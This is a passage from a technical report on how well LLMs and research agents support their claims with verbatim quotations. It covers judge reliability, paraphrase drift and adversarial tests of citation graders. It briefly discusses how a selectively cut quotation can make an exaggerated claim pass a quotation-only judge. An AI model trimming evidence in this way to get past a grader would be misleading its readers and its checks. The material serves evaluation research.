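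The weakest models mostly fail earlier, partly because of where they put their citations. GPT-4.1 mini tends to group its citations at the end of an answer, where the rule counts them only for the last claim. If a citation can apply back over five claims, the model's coverage rises from 50% to 86%.

GPT-5 Mini has the best score here, although it had the lowest support rate of the frontier models that Onweller and colleagues tested. Their test used whole web pages that the models had found themselves, so the two results don't conflict. The results suggest that a model's support rate depends heavily on the task and on how much text counts as evidence.

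### What the quotations leave out

When a quotation did not fully support a claim, the judge also classified the problem. It first checked whether the claim exaggerated a point in the quotation or added one that wasn't there (an unsupported addition). It sorted exaggerations into the same three types as in the filter examples: strength inflation, scope inflation (here, widening the group of patients) and causal upgrade. If a claim both exaggerated and added a point, the judge recorded the exaggeration.

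| Shortfall | All 14 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 2,725 | 98 | 347 |
| Strength inflation | 293 | 14 | 40 |
| Scope inflation | 115 | 9 | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 3,145 | 122 | 401 |

Unsupported additions make up 87% of the total. In one, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12th week. A clinician would have to open the guideline to confirm the timing, and the quotation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

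Quotations with no bearing on the claim were rare. Of the 7,049 claims that the 14 models made with at least one verified quotation, the judge rated 55% fully supported, 43% partly supported and under 2% unsupported. It found a contradiction in only two. The study suggests that the models often quoted too little to support the whole claim, and it gives no sign of widespread deception.

The judge could not have detected every kind of deception, because it recorded scope inflation only if the quotation itself mentioned the narrower group. If a guideline recommends a drug "for adults with diabetes" and the model stops quoting before those words, a claim that recommends the drug in general looks fully supported. The count of 115 therefore leaves out any case in which the model cut off the limiting words.

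### How far to trust the judge

The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed closely with two human annotators, who also co-wrote the study, when compared on 70 pairs of claims and quotations. It disagreed with one annotator on 6 pairs and with the other on 8, and it was stricter each time.

The scores for full support are therefore probably a little low. Of 30 pairs that the judge called partly supported, one annotator thought 4 were fully supported and the other thought 5 were. If the same proportions applied to each model's partly supported claims, Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 37% to between 45% and 47%, and GPT-5.4's from 76% to about 79%. This correction is rough because the sample is small, but it leaves most of the gap between the models.

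The researchers also ran two other judges on the full set. GPT-5 Mini gave similar results, with a kappa of 0.79 against the main judge. Grok 4.3 was stricter (kappa 0.65) and labeled 8% of the claims unsupported, four to five times the main judge's share. Outright non-support was rare with all three judges, but the exact rate depends on the judge.

The researchers ran the whole test three times. Claude Opus 5 scored 37%, 43% and 43%, and GPT-5.4 scored 76%, 81% and 79%. The headline figures come from the first round, which had the lowest score for both models.

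### Long sentences and short quotations

A long sentence usually makes more points than a short one, so it needs more evidence. Claude Opus 5 wrote 335 quoted claims of at least 35 words, compared with GPT-5.4's 154. However, it also scored lower on claims of similar length:

| Length of claim | GPT-5.4 fully supported | Claude Opus 5 fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 81.0% | 59.3% |
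| 25 to 34 words | 76.4% | 42.6% |
| 35 words or more | 72.1% | 28.1% |

If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, it would have fully supported about 45% of its quoted claims instead of 38%. Claim length therefore accounts for about 7 of the 39 percentage points between the two models. The amount of text quoted doesn't explain the rest, because GPT-5.4 quoted less per claim (about 261 characters, compared with about 285 for Claude Opus 5). GPT-5.4 seems to have been better at choosing which words to quote.

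The instructions may have made this problem worse by asking for "a SHORT verbatim passage". In a second test, the researchers asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes" and changed nothing else. Quotations became about 27% longer. The share of fully supported claims rose by 17 percentage points to 54% for Claude Opus 5 and by 13 points to 88% for GPT-5.4. Part of these gains may be chance, because they are measured from the first round alone. Measured from the average of the three rounds, the gains are 13 and 10 points.

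Adding one sentence to the prompt is an easy improvement, but it didn't help every model. GPT-4.1 mini attached verified quotations to only 21% of its claims under the new prompt, down from 36%, and its overall score fell from 13% to 8%. Claude Opus 5 still left almost half of its claims without full support.

### Evidence the model had read but not quoted

The answering model may have invented an unsupported addition or taken it from a part of the guideline that it read but didn't quote. To find out which, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, along with all the guideline sections that the answering model had received. DeepSeek had to copy out text that supported the claim, and the program then checked that the copied words were in the guideline.

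The search found support for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Together with the 244 claims that already had full support, that makes 560 of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 75.6% to 92.7% in the same way, so the gap between the models shrank from 38 points to less than 8. Most of Claude Opus 5's extra details seem to have come from the guidelines, including many that a reader could not have checked from the quotations alone.

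Of Claude Opus 5's remaining 98 claims, 13 had no verified quotation, 54 exaggerated what the quotation stated, and 31 contained additions that remained unexplained. The 54 exaggerations, about 8% of all its claims, deserve the most attention from a clinician, because a recommendation stronger than the quotation supports could change a patient's treatment.

The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%. The human annotators checked the support judge but not this search, and the program confirmed only that the copied words existed, not that they supported the claim. The prompt also asked only for supporting text, not for text that limited the claim. Running the same search on claims with deliberately altered doses or dates would show how often it wrongly reports support.

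### Why a judge needs two views

Claude Opus 5's answers score 37% if the judge reads only the quotations and 85% if a model may also search the guideline sections. Both figures are useful, but they answer different questions. The first is about whether a reader can verify the claim from the quotation, and the second about whether the source supports it. Neither view exposes every fault:

| What the judge reads | Quotation too thin | Quotation out of context | Selective quotation |
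|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation only | Catches it | Cannot see it | Cannot see it |
| The whole source | May pass it | Can catch it | Can catch it within that source |

A judge that reads only the quotation would accept the sentence about Indian property rights, because the quotation has the same wording as the claim. A judge that reads the page can see the question at the end. But when that second judge checks the claim that the filter removed 90% of lead and did not reduce nitrate, it will find the nitrate result in the study and may not notice that the quotation leaves it out.

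Running both checks is more useful than running either alone, because the two results together show what to fix. If only the source check passes, the quotation needs to be longer. If only the quotation check passes, the quotation is misleading. This is the most dangerous combination, because a reader who relies on the quotation will be convinced. If both fail, as they should for line D, the claim has to change.

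Asking the judge the two questions in separate calls costs more than combining them in one prompt, but it is safer. A judge that has the whole source in front of it may fill gaps in the quotation without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues tried to prevent this in people by hiding the source at first. The second call should not include the first verdict, because the judges tested by Brown and colleagues readily deferred to an expected answer.

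### GopherCite and the missing opponent

Reading the whole source doesn't help if the contrary evidence is somewhere else. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which introduced GopherCite, a model from the AI company DeepMind that answered each question with a claim and one quotation. The model could quote only words that occurred in a retrieved page. Human raters saw the claim, the quotation and the page's title, and decided whether the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true.

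GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual search queries and 67% of a set of questions that needed explanations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people are prone to answer falsely, raters judged 59% of the answers from one version of GopherCite to be plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative.

Some of the false answers relied on quotations taken out of context. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*. The missing context is that the book is a novel, and a judge might not learn this from the sentences on either side of the quotation.

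Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation favours false answers of this kind. Hardly anyone writes a web page to explain that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something is unlikely to find a quotation for the true answer.

They also warn about cherry-picked evidence. A quotation from one study can convince a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. They propose adding an opponent, a second model that looks for quotations against the claim. For line D, the opponent would quote "It did not reduce nitrate", and the judge would have to weigh both quotations. An opponent could also help with claims that no short quotation can establish, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim would stand if the opponent found no counterexample.

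That last rule is weak because an opponent can fail just because it searches badly. It can also mislead the judge with a selective quotation of its own. Against the accurate line A, it might quote the study's warning that nobody has tested the filter in homes. The warning is irrelevant to a claim about laboratory results, but a hasty judge might fail the line anyway.

### Does an opponent help?

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure, called a Tribunal. One model, the Advocate, quotes passages for or against a claim. A second, the Challenger, quotes counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Ordinary code checks that the quotations are genuine. An Auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without being told which model proposed it or which side it was meant to help. Code derives the verdict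 from the quotations the Auditor accepted, or abstains if there are none.

The test used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, the models received the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with unrelated passages. These are the results for the smallest model, with 9 billion parameters:

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
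|---|---|
| One judge, asked once | 186 |
| The same judge, majority of five runs | 196 |
| One judge, overruled whenever the Tribunal reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunal did better than the single judge, but no better than asking that judge five times, which cost about the same. Without a judge to fall back on, versions of the Tribunal with different models in the roles got only 153 to 164 claims right, because they abstained on almost half the claims. The results depended mainly on which model was the Auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations, so with this evidence, judging the quotations seems to have been harder than finding them.

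That is only a partial test of the GopherCite proposal, because the models were given the evidence and the Challenger had nothing to search for. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the roles could search archived web pages. The Tribunal got three fewer claims right than a single judge on each of two sets of 100 claims, and it needed at least 12 times as many calls to the model. One small model played every role, so a frontier model might make a better opponent. But there is little evidence so far that adding an opponent works better than spending the same money on repeated judging.

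These totals also don't measure selective evidence separately. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, so it tests this more directly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that AVeriTeC's original baseline almost never predicted this label correctly, even when given the fact-checkers' evidence, and that no system in a later competition scored above 0.1 on it.

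### Detecting half-truths and omissions

Misinformation researchers have studied a related problem, the half-truth, which is partly true but leaves out something important. *Beware of deception* (2023) trained a model to sort claims into true, half-true and false, using verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One half-truth was an advertisement's claim that Rick Scott had cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. The fact-checkers thought the connection between the cuts and the tax breaks was less clear than the advertisement suggested. The dataset includes a shortened version of their reasoning, so a model that reads it doesn't have to find the omission itself, but a citation grader usually does.

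Later methods try to find the missing information by comparison. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with other coverage and asks a language model what the article leaves out and why. From a sample of 500 English and 500 Chinese articles, it derives eight types of omission, including missing background, missing comparisons and playing down a risk. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as a sentence. For citation checking, this would be more useful than a label such as "comparative omission", because a person can check a sentence such as "the filter did not reduce nitrate" against the study.

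Omissions are hard to detect from the claim alone because they rarely change its subject. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading headlines shared much of their framing with the full articles, and that correcting them often depended more on restoring missing context than on extensive rewriting. *RCMN* (2026) tested models that received a message and limited context but not the full evidence. The models could often tell how readers would interpret the message but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when the answer depended on omitted information or displaced context. A judge that reads only a quotation also lacks the full evidence.

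A simpler approach is to look for inconsistencies in the evidence already collected. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares every pair of evidence items for a claim and flags possible cherry-picking if, for example, two items describe the same relation but with different or opposite subjects or objects. This rule would flag "the filter removes lead" and "the filter removes iron", although they are compatible. More seriously, a writer who cherry-picks well leaves out the contrary evidence, so the remaining items agree and don't trigger the rule.

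All of these methods were built for news, advertisements or other public claims, so their results may not carry over to citations in research reports. Checking only the cited study is easier than looking for contrary evidence in other sources. A program can search the study for sentences that limit the claim, confirm that they are genuine, and show them to the judge beside the original quotation. A search of other sources could continue indefinitely, and a report that passes it has been checked only against the documents the program could reach.

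## How meaning shifts when evidence is restated

A slight misreading of the filter study is enough to produce line E, "The filter cuts lead by 90% in homes". A deep research agent often writes its report from summaries instead of the original pages. One model call takes notes on a page, another condenses the notes and a third drafts the text, so a finding may be reworded several times before it reaches the reader.

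Paraphrase drift here means restating evidence in a way that changes what it would justify, for example by dropping a condition or using a stronger verb. The term has no settled technical definition, and researchers study parts of the problem under names such as overgeneralisation, certainty distortion and the "broken telephone" effect. Line B has not drifted, because it rewords the study but keeps its meaning.

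### From the study to line E in four steps

Suppose an agent restates the filter study four times:

| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "In laboratory tests, the filter removed 90% of lead from tap water." | Drops the nitrate result and the warning that nobody has tested the filter in homes |
| Summary | "In tests, the filter removed 90% of lead from tap water." | Drops the laboratory condition |
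| Draft | "The filter removes 90% of lead from tap water." | Turns a past result into a general property |
| Report (line E) | "The filter cuts lead by 90% in homes." | Adds the untested setting |

A grader that compares each version only with the one before could pass all four. The notes and the summary only leave things out, so what remains still follows. The draft claims more than the summary, but the grader could accept it because a filter that did well in tests will probably do well again. Line E claims more than the draft, but the grader could accept that too because people mostly drink tap water at home. A grader that compared line E directly with the study would fail it.

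This couldn't happen if the grader insisted on strict entailment at every step. When each version strictly follows from the one before, the last also follows from the first. But a grader that accepts good reasons short of proof tolerates a small loss each time, and the losses add up. Suppose it passes any version that is at least 90% likely to be true given the previous one, and that each version depends only on the one before. After four steps, the guarantee has fallen to

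$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

The filter example is worse than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that nothing in the study matters beyond what each version passes on. The notes left out the warning about homes, which matters a great deal to line E. A grader would be right to pass the notes because they are accurate, but the omission made the later error possible.

The final check on a citation should therefore compare the report's sentence with the original source. Step-by-step checks can then help find where an error began. The final grader needs the original text, but agents often pass on only their conclusions. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that receives a polished answer without the earlier uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look.

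### Broader conclusions from a single summary

A single restatement is often enough to widen a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about particular people or things becomes a generic one, with no quantity attached. "Among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery…" becomes a statement about bariatric surgery.
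- The past tense becomes the present. Coffee that "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats becomes coffee that "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes advice. A study that supports a Mediterranean diet becomes a recommendation that doctors should consider it.

They called a conclusion generalised if it had any of these broader forms. These are the numbers for 100 medical abstracts, under a plain request for a summary and under a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

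| Text | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested that way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made inaccurate summaries more likely, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that models read generic statements too broadly, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests.

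For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by medical experts. The models' summaries were more likely to contain a generalised conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than double the experts' rate.

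The coding is also strict. It counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, although many readers would accept either wording and few graders would fail a summary for it. The figures therefore measure how often the models used broader language, and the share of summaries that would mislead someone is probably lower.

### From quotation to free synthesis

In their 2024 study, Worledge and colleagues measured what happens to verifiability as answers move away from quotation. They defined five kinds of answer:

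- Extractive: a list of passages from the sources.
- Quoted: word-for-word quotations joined by a few other words.
- Paraphrased: new wording with exactly the same information as the quotations.
- Entailed: new wording that may leave things out and draw conclusions, but adds nothing the quotations don't support.
- Abstractive: free synthesis, which may include claims without a source.

Thirty-one trained annotators judged answers to 480 questions. They found the answers more useful but harder to verify as the wording moved further from direct quotation. GPT-4 wrote the freest answers from memory, and a separate program added citations afterwards. The citations supported every claim in 43% of the sentences in these answers, less than half the share for extractive answers, which quote their sources.

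Checking a sentence also took up to three times as long as with the quoted answers. Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the time. A reader only has to make sure that the context doesn't change a quotation's meaning, but also has to check the rewording when the evidence is paraphrased.

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers from the quoted answer without seeing the original passages, so these answers were already two steps from the source. One question asked for an explanation of the Episcopal Church's hierarchy for a third-grader. The quoted answer mentioned the church's emphasis on "shared authority", and the entailed answer cited that quotation for the sentence "They work together to make sure everyone agrees". People can share authority and still outvote each other, so the sentence adds a claim about agreement that the definition of an entailed answer rules out.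 Worledge and colleagues present the sentence as an example of useful simplification, which shows how easily a change in meaning can be mistaken for good style.

### Rewriting the same text many times

Repeated rewriting can change a text in ways that a one-step test doesn't predict. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 model calls, with six models and three tasks. Rephrasing changed the texts less than asking a model to continue them or take inspiration from them. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but by the ninth step the ranking had reversed and Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. The study measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, so it doesn't show how quickly rewrites lose the source's support.

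Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, looked at facts. They had small models translate texts from English into other languages and back, up to 100 times, and compared every version with the original. One news item began with a lorry driver who received a fine after his load of slabs wrote off a car worth £50,000. With Llama 3.1 8B and Thai as the other language, the story changed as follows:

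| Round trips | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|
| 0 | The value of a car, in pounds |
| 2 | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A fine for a bus, in dollars |
| 50 | Compensation for the bus, in dollars |
| 100 | Compensation for a small car, in dollars |

The number 50,000 appears in every version, so a keyword check for it would pass them all. Translation through Thai did the most damage, and translation through French did far less. Longer chains of rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no research agent translates its notes into Thai and back 100 times, so we can infer little about current systems from the speed of the decline.

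The most relevant study for citations, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also covers newer models. Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with the original, without being told which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the explanation.

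When the language models tested paraphrased scientific sentences, they changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote the sentences as news, they changed it in 44% to 75%. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Journalists writing news about the same findings changed certainty in only 24% of cases, although they had worked under different conditions. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46%.

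Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times, comparing each version with the original sentence. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but changes in the radiology sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and no rewrite lowered it again, the figure after five would be 67%. One possible reason the actual figure is lower is that some sentences have few hedges to begin with, and others have none left after earlier rewrites.

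Changing the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, doesn't reliably prevent shifts in meaning. With three added instructions, including one to preserve certainty, the average share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The remaining errors were roughly balanced between too certain and too cautious, which improves the average but doesn't help a reader who relies on one sentence. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature 0, and Mohamed and colleagues also found less distortion at low temperatures. However, Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed 9% to 20% more often at temperature 0.

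### Drift inside research agents

An agent's steps vary more than the steps in these chains, because each may combine several sources. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. In each system, some agents summarise search results, some write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers used a language model to check sampled sentences from each agent against that agent's own inputs, looking for unsupported content and missing citations.

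Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. In a system called MS-Agent, only 1 of 110 sampled summary sentences had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote notes from several documents made mistakes in 71% of its sentences, and about four-fifths of those mistakes were unsupported content.

The low error rate for single documents seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's results, but the two studies used different standards. Changing "was" to "is" is unlikely to make a summary fail a general test of support. The studies also used different models, and the weaker model in a third system, TrajectoryKit, made mistakes in 15% of its single-document summary sentences.

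Hirsch and colleagues then checked the final reports against the original pages. The citations supported 59% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's. For each failure, the program worked backwards through the agents until it found one whose output didn't match its inputs. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors it traced began with the orchestrator. In one chain, a search agent invented a claim, and the note-writer and orchestrator repeated it faithfully, so checking the orchestrator against its own inputs would not have caught the error.

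The program can also trace an error all the way to the original page and find that every step passes, even though the final sentence failed against its source. It then attributes the error to no agent. Drift in small, tolerable steps would produce this result. The shares above exclude these cases because they cover only errors attributed to an agent. Some of these cases would be tracing mistakes rather than true drift, since the program's verdicts on single steps matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences.

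One remedy was to give the orchestrator passages from the original pages instead of the notes. On a set of 50 tasks, the share of AI-Q's sentences with full support then rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the standard error on each figure is about 4 points, so the gain could be chance. The share of accurate citations rose more clearly, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

Errors that start early have more time to spread. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run, according to *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). An open-source system had fewer such early errors and more late ones. But a wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs that reached the correct answer from unsupported intermediate evidence.

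### Changes that graders find hard

Graders struggle most when a restatement changes a few small words but keeps the topic and main figure. It may drop a hedge, widen the scope, introduce a causal verb, or change a date or denominator. For example, "had not been tested in homes by 2019" may become "has not been tested in homes", and "removed lead from 90% of samples" may become "removed 90% of lead from samples".

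The problem with dates can arise without any rewording. If the filter study dates from 2019, its sentence "Performance in homes has not been tested" was true when the researchers wrote it. A 2026 report that copies the sentence as a current fact may be wrong, and a verbatim check would still pass it.

The best evidence on these shifts concerns hedges. Belem and colleagues tried older classifiers that score the certainty of one text at a time. These gave nearly everything a high score, so they couldn't separate moderately certain wording from very certain wording. Their judge did better by comparing both texts side by side. On 240 pairs, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual annotator. But the 129 annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect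 agreement), so gold labels for this kind of drift are noisy.

Some hedges may disappear before an agent reads the source. *SciZoom* (2026) found that cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models removing hedges when they help write papers, but the trend alone can't establish the cause. If an abstract has already lost its hedges, a grader that compares a report with it can't detect the loss.

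### Comparing slot by slot

A judge that gives one overall verdict can let a strong match on the main figure outweigh a small mismatch elsewhere. A slot-by-slot comparison makes the mismatch harder to overlook. The grader fills in the same short form for the source and for the claim, with a slot for each feature that often drifts, and then compares the entries. For line E, the form would look like this:

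| Slot | Filter study | Line E |
|---|---|---|
| Population (what the claim is about) | Lead in tap water | Lead in household water |
| Condition | Laboratory | Homes |
| Quantity | 90% of the lead | 90% of the lead |
| Certainty | One past result, with a warning about homes | Stated as a general fact |

Only the quantity matches fully. A grader that has to write "laboratory" next to "homes" is less likely to accept the line just because the percentage is right.

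The same form works on one of Peters and Chin-Yee's real examples. An abstract concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did:

| Slot | Abstract's conclusion | LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Condition | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week, through 26 weeks | None given |
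| Quantity | Better than placebo for blood sugar, no effect on BMI | "Effective and safe" |
| Certainty | "Was superior" | "Is" |

The summary omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. It also adds the word "safe", which isn't in the conclusion, so the grader would have to look for evidence of safety elsewhere in the paper.

An empty slot is sometimes harmless, so the grader has to check whether dropping the entry makes the claim apply to more cases. "In tests, the filter removed 90% of lead" omits the word "laboratory" but is still true, because it reports what happened. "The filter removes 90% of lead" omits the same word and is too broad, because it covers every setting. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it classifies the changes that models make in rewriting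 scientific text. It separates new notation with the same meaning from dropped details, altered content and removed hedges, such as the loss of "weakly" from a reported increase.

For claims with causal verbs, the form also needs a slot that records whether the source reports an association or an effect. Claims about the current state of things need a slot for the date. The quantity slot should include the denominator, which would have caught the error that moved the £50,000 from a car to a fine.

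A language model that fills in the form can make mistakes. For example, if it has just read "in laboratory conditions" in the study, it may enter that condition for a claim that doesn't contain it. Filling in the claim's slots first, with the source hidden, would reduce this risk. The argument for using slots is based on the kinds of drift these studies found, but none of the studies measured whether such a form reduces a grader's errors. To find out, a developer would have to compare the form with a single-verdict judge on the same labelled claims.

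## Testing graders with adversarial paraphrases

Ordinary reports are poor tests of how a grader handles small errors, such as a lost hedge or a swapped number, because each kind appears only occasionally. Developers therefore introduce the errors themselves through adversarial paraphrases, which are controlled rewordings of claims that people have already labelled. They then check whether the grader's verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

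### Four versions of one claim

A full test of line A, the accurate copy of the filter study's first sentence, would use four versions:

| Version | Example | Correct verdict | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | "Nine-tenths of the lead was taken out in lab tests." (line B) | Pass | Rejecting a claim because its words are unfamiliar |
| Near-copy that breaks support | "The filter removed 90% of nitrate from tap water in laboratory conditions." (line C) | Fail | Accepting a claim because most of its words match |
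| Rewording that breaks support | "At home, the device takes out nine-tenths of the lead." | Fail | Accepting a claim because its topic matches |
| The same claim, judged again | Line A | Same as before | Random variation |

A test needs faithful rewordings, false near-copies and reworded false claims, so that a grader can't score perfectly by passing everything or failing everything. The reworded false claims are the easiest to forget. If a developer added only faithful rewordings to the near-copies from PAWS and HANS, a grader could score perfectly by failing every claim that matches the source in nearly all its words and passing the rest, even though that rule would pass the false claim about homes.

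It also helps to score all versions of a claim together. If the grader gets credit for a claim only when it judges every version correctly, it can't score well by being consistently lenient or consistently strict.

### Subtracting the noise

Because an LLM judge can change its verdict even on identical input, a raw count of flips overstates the effect of wording. Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs of claim and evidence. After a faithful rewording, 24 verdicts flip. When the developer simply runs the original pairs again, 10 verdicts flip. Agreement is 176/200 = 0.88 across the two wordings and 190/200 = 0.95 on the rerun, so the difference is

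$$0.88-0.95=-0.07.$$

Rewording therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points, not 12. This estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points if no pair flipped both times.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied this subtraction to 25 judges. They reworded the instructions to the judge and left the text under judgment alone. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was factually correct and its partner asked whether the statement was accurate. Across 880 items, these were the average losses in agreement beyond what a rerun produced:

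| Task | Possible answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

After the researchers accounted for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two losses clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. The loss on coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points when they merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", so the number of possible answers explains much of it. Verdicts would probably change more often under a citation rubric with a "partial support" grade than under one with only pass and fail.

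None of these tasks involves checking a claim against a source. The judges relied on prior knowledge to decide whether statements were true, so the figures don't apply to citation grading. A developer could still use the method to test a citation grader, applying it to the rubric as well as to the claims.

Subtraction can make a very noisy judge look stable. When rating coherence, Llama 3 8B always agreed with itself on a rerun, but its agreement fell 33 points after rewording. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement fell only 0.2 points, but it agreed with itself on just 63% of reruns, so its agreement had little room to fall.

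The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a judge passes a claim with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, and the developer repeats both wordings to measure the noise. The expected difference in agreement is then

$$-(p-q)^2.$$

If the judge always passes a claim under one wording and always fails it under the other, the difference for that claim is −1. If this happens with 20% of claims, the average difference is −0.20. If the probability of passing instead changes by 0.2 on every claim, the average difference is only −0.04, although the pass rate may have changed just as much. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result when a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of reruns.

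The noise can also depend on how the developer runs the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings through a direct connection, but 68.4% when an agent program sent it the items in batches of fifty. Its measured sensitivity to wording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points in the batched set-up, even though its ratings were less reliable. A developer should therefore measure both repeatability and sensitivity to wording in the same set-up that will grade the reports.

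### Every rewrite needs a human label

These calculations assume that the rewordings labelled faithful keep the original meaning. Language models write most of them, and Belem and colleagues found that such models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it. If a paraphrase changes "may remove lead" to "removes lead", a grader is right to reject the new claim, but the test counts this as a false rejection.

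Errors like this can change a result considerably. Suppose that 8 of the 24 flips followed rewrites that changed the meaning, and that none of those 8 pairs flipped on the rerun. Without those pairs, 16 of the remaining 192 verdicts flipped after rewording and 10 flipped on the rerun, so the effect of wording falls from 7 points to about 3.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone trying to make line A unsupported might change "90% of lead" to "most of the lead". The study still supports that claim, so the test would wrongly count it as a false acceptance if a grader passed it.

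In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) first tried to build a test from legal texts by having a language model subtly alter passages so that their citations no longer supported them. Human reviewers found that the model often changed text that belonged to a different citation. Verma dropped these examples and altered the citations by rule instead. Three legal analysts then labelled a sample without seeing the intended answers. On average, they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for legal briefs, although the sample had only 23 citations from each.

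*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan et al., 2026) had two annotators screen every altered report. They kept a version only if the change affected the intended part of the argument, left the rest close to the original, and was noticeable but not glaring. This is thorough, but the annotators had to know which defect they were looking for, and someone who knows that a claim is meant to be defective may find a reason to call it defective. It is safer to have people label each rewrite as they would any other claim, then compare their labels with the intended ones.

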